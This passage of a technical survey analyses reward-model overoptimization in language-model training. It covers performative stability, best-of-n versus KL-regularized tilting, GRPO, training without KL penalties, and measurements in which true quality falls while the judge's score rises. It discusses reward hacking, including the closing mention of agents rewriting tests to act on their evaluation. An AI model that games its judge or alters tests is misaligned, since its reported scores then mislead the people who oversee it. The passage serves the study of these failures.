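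The derivation also reveals a practical difficulty. To compute the steering term, the trainer needs to know the true quality of each response, which is what the judge was supposed to estimate. The remedy of Gauthier and colleagues, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the term to the policy's objective. The "relaxed" version uses

−( r(y) − u(y) )·‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. It penalizes overrated responses and favours underrated ones, but still requires u. The "lookahead" version replaces the correction with the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the response was probably overrated.

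Gauthier and colleagues first tested relaxed FPO in a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural network as the reward model. Standard training drifted away from the best action, while FPO reached it. Making both hidden layers of the network eight times as wide largely eliminated this problem, even without FPO. Enlarging the store of recent data from 1 to 500 examples did not consistently help, but keeping all the data brought standard training close to the optimum.

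The straight-line example also recovers when the designer keeps all the data, because old responses stop the fit from swinging so far. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that retraining on data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 steps. At each step the model wrote eight short candidate responses, the reward model's score (plus any FPO correction) selected one, and both models trained on that response. A frozen copy of the original language model supplied the preferences. A larger model then compared answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

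| Comparison | FPO wins | Standard wins | Ties | FPO win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Relaxed FPO has an unfair advantage here, since it consults the source of the preferences when it selects a response and standard training doesn't. Lookahead FPO is a fairer comparison, and its advantage is small, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The experiment used one random seed, and the preferences were based on the probability the frozen model assigned to a response, not on whether the response was true. The comparisons also leave out the original model, so they don't show whether standard training made that model worse.

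*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same vocabulary for a different game, in which the leader and the follower are both response policies. The leader writes a response, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people will prefer. The preferences stay fixed, so nobody retrains a judge. The game has a unique equilibrium when each policy has a KL penalty. Without the penalties, the leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees the actual response and not just the probabilities it was drawn from.

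### Stable judges and optimal judges

If retraining converges, it converges to a judge that fits the data it produces. *Performative Prediction* calls this property performative stability and gives a general theory of it. A prediction is performative if it influences the data on which it will be tested. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other parameters have a lower average loss on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if its average loss on D(θ) is no higher than any other model's average loss on the data that other model would produce. In strategic classification, the performatively optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

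A coin example shows how the stable model can differ from the one with the lowest error. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so it depends partly on the prediction. The stable model matches the true probability it produces, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. But the model with the lowest squared error on the data it produces has θ = 1/3, because a larger θ makes the coin more predictable. Frankel and Kartik's designer, by contrast, gains by committing to a rule less sensitive than the fixed point.

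Predicting quality accurately and producing a good policy are also different goals for a judge. In the straight-line example at λ = 2, the stable slope is 0.19 and 35% of responses have the right length. The best slope to commit to is 0.45, which raises the share to 38%. At that slope, no small change can improve quality, so by the covariance rule length and quality have zero covariance. A least-squares fit to the resulting responses would therefore have a slope of zero, and a designer who kept refitting would abandon her best judge because it no longer predicts quality.

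A judge that can represent u exactly is stable from the first round if the policy can still produce every response, because optimization doesn't change the quality of a given response. But when scores are capped, the threshold judge from the previous section can lead to higher average quality.

*Performative Prediction* also proves when repeated retraining converges. The theorem has three conditions.

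1. The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, so that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction.
2. The gradient of the loss changes by at most κ per unit of change in the parameters or the data. (The paper writes β for κ.)
3. The data distribution is not too sensitive to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, D(θ) moves by at most ε times as much, where ε < γ/κ.

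In the theorem, the movement of D(θ) is the transport cost with c(x,y) set to the distance between x and y. Under these conditions, if the designer retrains from two starting models, the distance between the resulting models is at most εκ/γ times the distance between the starting ones. Since this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails.

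### How far a change in scores moves the policy

The third condition is easier to meet with a KL-regularized policy than with classic best responses. Suppose the designer changes every score by at most d, and let h(y) be the change for response y. Add the change gradually, using scores r(y) + s·h(y) with s going from 0 to 1. For any event A, such as "the response is too long", the calculation behind the covariance rule gives

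dP(A)/ds = Cov(1_A, h)/β,

where 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. That of 1_A is at most ½, and that of h is at most d because h lies between −d and d. The rate is therefore at most d/(2β) in size, and so is the total change in P(A) as s goes from 0 to 1.

This derivation is ours, and the bound is nearly exact for small score changes. When β = 1 and two responses have equal reference probabilities, changing their scores from 0.05 and −0.05 to −0.05 and 0.05 lowers the first response's probability from 0.525 to 0.475. That is a drop of about 0.05, and the bound for this change (d = 0.1) is also 0.05.

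No such bound holds for Hardt and colleagues' agents. If half of all households own 99 books, lowering the bar from 149 books to 148 makes that half buy 49 books each. *Performative Prediction* shows with a simpler example that such jumps can rule out a stable model. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the paper's credit-scoring simulation, however, strategic applicants' responses vary smoothly with the classifier, because their gains are proportional to their score and their costs grow with the square of the change they make.

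To apply the convergence theorem to a judge, we need to connect scores with parameters. Suppose that moving the parameters by one unit changes no score by more than K, and that no two labelled responses, written as vectors, are more than R apart. Then ε is at most R·K/(2β), and the third condition holds whenever

β > R·K·κ/(2γ).

A sufficiently strong KL penalty therefore makes the data insensitive enough, but the loss must still be smooth and strongly convex. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked their small reward model at 81 points in training and found that the loss curved downward in some direction at every one. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex, but it may not be enough for a network.

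*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This fits the exponential tilt, because two judges with different parameters but the same scores produce the same policy, and the bound above is stated in terms of scores.

Weak penalties remain a problem under either approach. With β = 0.001, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run, a change of 0.002 in the scores makes the bound equal to 1, which rules out nothing. Retraining can also overshoot even when the policy responds smoothly. In the straight-line example with λ = 5, the policy's response to the slope is smooth but too strong.

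### Searching for a good judge

Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury's best payoff can be hard to compute, even approximately. A designer might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that cannot be improved by changing a single label. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even this is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a class of local-search problems for which nobody knows a general efficient algorithm.

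Stable models can be just as hard to find. If εκ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. These are worst-case results, so retraining may still work on a particular problem, as it does in the straight-line example at λ = 2.

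Local search is much easier for the judge designer if she knows u and can score every response separately. Suppose each score must be 0 or B. When no change to a single score would raise average quality, all the above-average responses score B and all the below-average ones score 0. This is the condition for the best judge in the previous section, so every local optimum is also global.

Some versions of strategic classification are also easy to solve. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study agents who benefit in proportion to a linear score and whose costs grow smoothly, for example with the squared distance they move. In their model, only agents with negative labels manipulate. The designer's problem is then convex for two standard loss functions, so she can find the best classifier by repeatedly making small changes that reduce her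 loss.

### Who bears the cost

A classifier that is best for the designer may be worse for the people it judges. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's accuracy with its social burden, the average cost of acceptance for deserving people. It assumes that moving to features with a higher chance of a positive label costs more, and that moving to a lower chance is free. Every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on that chance. Accuracy improves as the threshold rises from the level that would be best without gaming to the Stackelberg equilibrium, where it is highest, but any such gain also increases the burden.

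In the book example, a deserving household with 100 books pays nothing when the bar is 100, 0.80 when it is 120 and 1.96 when it is 149. Undeserving households with 71 to 99 books still get in at the middle bar, but a school might accept those errors to reduce what deserving households pay. Milli and colleagues also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as accuracy improves.

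The penalty β·KL(π‖π0) can deprive users of better answers, even though it isn't an expense to anyone. Suppose the judge is accurate and G/β is 3. A prompt with a reference pass rate of 50% ends up at 95%, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 17%. Halving β would raise these rates to 99.8% and 80%. Almost all the benefit would go to people who ask the second kind of question, such as speakers of a language that the reference policy handles badly. A strong penalty can therefore disadvantage some groups much as a high bar does. But the school becomes more accurate by making deserving families pay more, whereas a judge designer who shares users' goals does better only when users get better answers.

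## How closely real training and sampling follow the model

Most of the results so far assume that optimization ends at the exponential tilt. Developers can approach the tilt by sampling several responses and keeping the best one, which produces a similar distribution. They can also use gradient training, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, but its results are less predictable. Some researchers who train models to reason now omit the KL penalty.

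### Best-of-n sampling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference policy. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the reference probability of scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the reference probability of scoring strictly lower. The first term is the chance that no draw beats y, and the second is the chance that every draw falls below it.

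The formula depends only on the order of the scores. In the political example, best-of-3 returns the neutral response with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, whether the scores are 1 and 2 or 0 and 3. Under the tilt, changing from the first pair of scores to the second raised this probability from 0.23 to 0.69.

A judge designer therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If she knows true quality, she should rank responses by it, because best-of-n then returns the best response in every sample. The threshold judge that Wang and colleagues recommend for the tilt does worse under best-of-n. Take the earlier example with qualities 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With n = 4, truthful scores give an average quality of 1.21. Scores of 0, 0 and 2 give 0.91, because the middling response now ties with the worst one.

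Best-of-n is nevertheless a tilt of a kind. Suppose each response has a very small reference probability, and let t(y) be the share of reference responses that score below y. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of y by about

n·t(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = n·exp( (n − 1)·log t(y) ).

This is the exponential tilt for a judge whose score is log t(y), at optimization pressure λ = n − 1. The covariance rule therefore applies with log t as the score, so one more draw helps if true quality and log t covary positively among the responses that best-of-n currently returns. We derive this from Beirami and colleagues' formula.

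Aminian and colleagues study soft best-of-n, which also draws n responses but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·r). It approaches best-of-n as λ grows, and the exact tilt for r as n grows.

Both methods choose from n draws, so they can raise a response's probability at most n-fold, and rare faults therefore do little harm when n is small. In the four-score example, best-of-100 reaches an average quality of 0.89, while the tilt never exceeds 0.83. Best-of-n would need about 31,000 draws to return the worthless top-scoring responses as often as the tilt does at λ = 10.

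### The distance that best-of-n moves

Papers often state the KL divergence of best-of-n as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from the tilt form, because the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log t over the returned responses, and log t averages −1/n over them.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their example has two equally likely responses with scores of 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for large n it nearly always returns the better one. The divergence is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

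| n | Exact KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most 0.02 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long responses and moderate n, but it can be far off when most of the probability is on a few short answers.

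### Predictions that hold for best-of-n

On a single prompt, picking the highest-scoring response in a sample preserves the share of good responses at each score, as the tilt does. Suppose the highest score is s. Each draw with that score is a random draw from the reference responses that score s, so picking one of them at random doesn't change the share of good ones. This argument is ours, and it requires random tie-breaking. A developer who broke ties in favour of longer responses could change the share.

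The log-odds rule for pass rates does not hold for best-of-n sampling. If the reference policy passes with probability p, best-of-n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, regardless of the reward gap. The table compares the tilt at G/β = 5 with best-of-91 because both give the same pass rate when p is 1%.

| Reference pass rate | Tilt, G/β = 5 | Best-of-91 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |
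| 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 9% |

Calibration across pooled prompts can still fail. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, optimization lowered the share of passes that were good from 88% to 60%. Best-of-91 also lowers it to 60%.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the gold score. To train the GPT-3 models, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy.

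With d = √KL, the gains in gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d),

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at e² ≈ 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

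The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted the data at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this curve also fitted results from methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

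In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to make similar progress. No policy can have a higher average proxy score than the tilt at the same KL, so the trained policies were some distance from the tilt. The formula for best-of-n can only overstate its KL, so correcting it would widen the gap. Most of the runs had no KL penalty, so the tilt was not the optimum of their training objective.

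At a given KL, adding a penalty raised the proxy score, as the theory predicts, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, moving a policy closer to the tilt raises its score from the judge without improving its responses.

### Recent measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and applied both best-of-n and the exponential tilt to the same samples.

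They wanted to know how the highest attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It bounds the average gain in quality by

σ·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the square-root bound derived earlier. For the other part, note that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. A policy can't do better than pick the best of those, and the best of m independent normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ·√(2·log m).

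The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the evidence favoured √(log M).

The theory implies that developers should let the KL limit grow with log M, so a tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Best-of-n and tilting gave almost the same fits, which suggests the choice between them matters little for this pattern. But Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so their results don't show whether gradient training reaches the tilted distribution.

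Recent training runs show true quality falling while the judge's score rises. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge checks responses against a rubric, a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that quality peaked early and then fell rapidly in health and finance. Refining the rubrics with several excellent and varied responses delayed the decline, which fits the earlier finding that errors among the highest-scoring responses are the most harmful.

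*Autorubric* (2026) reports a different failure. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell to 0.698 by the fifth. If training had stayed at the exact optimum, greater optimization pressure could not have caused this drop, because the tilt's average score never falls as λ rises. The KL divergence stayed bounded throughout, so a bounded KL doesn't guarantee that training is still working.

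### When the algorithm changes the objective

Even with a KL penalty, a training algorithm may optimize something other than the stated objective. Many reasoning models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

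The division cancels any change in the scale of the scores, so a designer can't strengthen the incentive by doubling them. It also gives different prompts different incentives. With a pass/fail judge and a pass rate of p, the gap between a pass and a fail becomes

1 / √( p·(1 − p) ).

This gap is 2 at a pass rate p of 50% and about 10 at 1%, and it changes as training changes p. The log-odds rule doesn't describe this algorithm, because the rule assumes one fixed gap for all prompts.

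*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies a separate problem with the usual GRPO penalty. Each token affects which tokens can follow, and so how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. The correct gradient includes this future divergence, but GRPO's token-by-token penalty leaves it out, so training can settle on a policy other than the tilt.

### Training without a KL penalty

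Several recent papers on reasoning models set β to zero, for different reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) argues that a penalty would discourage the model from exploring behaviour it rarely produces, such as answering without lengthy reasoning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites earlier evidence that removing the penalty improves performance. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of its two processors.

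*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program checks the final answer, because the program, unlike a learned reward model, does not become unreliable on unfamiliar responses. This argument is reasonable for the correctness of the answer, but the program doesn't check the explanation that precedes it. We also can't tell from these papers how common the practice is at the largest AI companies.

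Without the penalty, the best policy no longer depends on the reference, but training still starts from the reference and moves in small steps. Suppose each update maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, with weight 1/η, for moving away from the most recent policy. This resets the reference at every step, so by the earlier result on resets, k exact updates produce the tilt at λ = kη. With η fixed, the number of steps plays the role of 1/β, and the optimization pressure grows until training stops.

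In this idealized account, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is λ·E[r] − log Z, and its derivative with respect to λ is λ·Var(r). While the variance of the scores stays roughly constant, the divergence should grow with the square of λ, so doubling the number of steps should quadruple it. Gao and colleagues observed approximately quadratic growth in their runs without a KL penalty. On-policy training (training on the policy's own latest responses) therefore did not keep the policy near the reference, although PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift. Steady movement in almost any direction would also produce quadratic growth, so this observation only weakly supports the tilt.

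Without a KL penalty, the manipulation cost is the updates and samples needed to move far from the reference. Training can reinforce a rewarded response only after the policy produces it. A response with reference probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear, and 1/p is the exponential of its surprisal. The KL penalty, by comparison, is only β times the surprisal. If a prompt's pass rate is 0.1%, a group of 64 responses has a 94% chance of containing no pass. With a pass/fail judge, all the scores then equal the group's mean, so GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

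Unlike the KL penalty, this cost ends once training has made a response common. A rare fault can therefore go unnoticed for most of a run and spread quickly once the policy finds it.

### Language models as strategic advisers

Language models can also take part in the original classification game by advising the people a classifier judges. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how simulated people should divide their effort among features such as education and income. They tested five settings with 1,000 people in each, and compared the advice with the theoretical best response. The prompts included each person's features and the purpose of the decision, but not the classifier.

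| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The figures are average increases in the classifier's score. A model can raise the score more than the best response does, because the best response maximizes the score minus the cost of effort. Xie and colleagues note that the models sometimes recommend more effort than the gain is worth. They conclude that the theory is a reasonable approximation for populations.

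Loan approval is an exception. In the best response, most of the effort goes into increasing the number of real estate loans, which raises the classifier's score but doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. GPT-5 mainly recommended reducing debt, using less of the available credit and raising income, which is sensible advice for a borrower but had almost no effect on the score. An adviser who doesn't know the rule cannot exploit quirks like the one for real estate loans, but training against a judge can find them by trial and error.

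The theory also gives everyone in a setting the same effort allocation, because the classifier is linear and the costs are shared. The models gave different people different advice and spread effort more evenly across features. This pattern looks more like the population with private costs than the households in the book example. But the study compares models with a formula, not with people, and none of the models was trained against the classifier.

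### A fixed budget of effort

In the rival account of Wang and Huang, the follower has no reference policy, only a fixed budget of effort to divide among measured and unmeasured dimensions of quality. Effort e_i on dimension i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns. The designer wants to maximize the sum of w_i·g_i(e_i), where w_i is the importance of dimension i. The agent instead uses the weights

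θ·r_i + (1 − θ)·w_i for measured dimensions,

(1 − θ)·w_i for unmeasured ones,

where r_i > 0 is the judge's reward and θ, between 0 and 1, is the judge's influence on the agent. (The paper writes λ for θ.)

Their main proposition includes the result that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than under the designer's ideal division. They get strictly less if both divisions give every dimension some effort, and the designer's payoff is lower than under the ideal division.

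For example, suppose clarity is measured and accuracy is not, both matter equally to the designer (w = 1), and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With a total effort of 1, an equal split is best for the designer. If r = 1 and θ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. The agent does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so clarity gets 0.8 and accuracy 0.2. The designer's payoff falls from 1.41 to 1.34.

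Wang and Huang present the proposition as a consequence of axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation is limited. But most of the conclusion comes from a separate assumption about how the agent weights those dimensions, which the axioms do not imply. The agent gives every dimension a fraction 1 − θ of its true weight and adds an extra reward for the measured ones, so with total effort fixed, effort has to move toward the measured dimensions. The basic model also assumes that effort on one dimension does nothing for the others. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured dimensions can benefit from effort on related measured ones, but argue that some underinvestment remains.

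The two models predict different effects on accuracy when a designer strengthens the reward for clarity. In the effort model, accuracy must fall. Doubling r to 2, for example, cuts the share of effort spent on accuracy from 0.2 to 0.1. In the KL-regularized model, the covariance rule implies that the effect depends on the reference policy. Suppose half of its responses are clear, and that 80% of the clear ones and 40% of the unclear ones are accurate. A judge that rewards only clarity, with G/β = 3, raises the share of clear responses to 95% and average accuracy from 60% to 78%. If clear responses were less accurate than unclear ones, average accuracy would fall.

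The most informative experiment would reward clarity on prompts where clarity and accuracy are unrelated in the reference policy's responses. The KL model predicts that accuracy would stay the same, while the effort model predicts that it would fall. On prompts where the two are positively correlated, an increase in accuracy would be weaker evidence for the KL model, because effort put into clarity might also improve accuracy.

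Wang and Huang also predict that giving a model more tools will worsen its unmeasured qualities, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than evaluators can check them. Doubling the number of tools from ten to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. The KL model makes no general prediction about the number of tools. It also rules out agents using tools to act on the evaluation itself, for example by rewriting tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate class of reward hacking.
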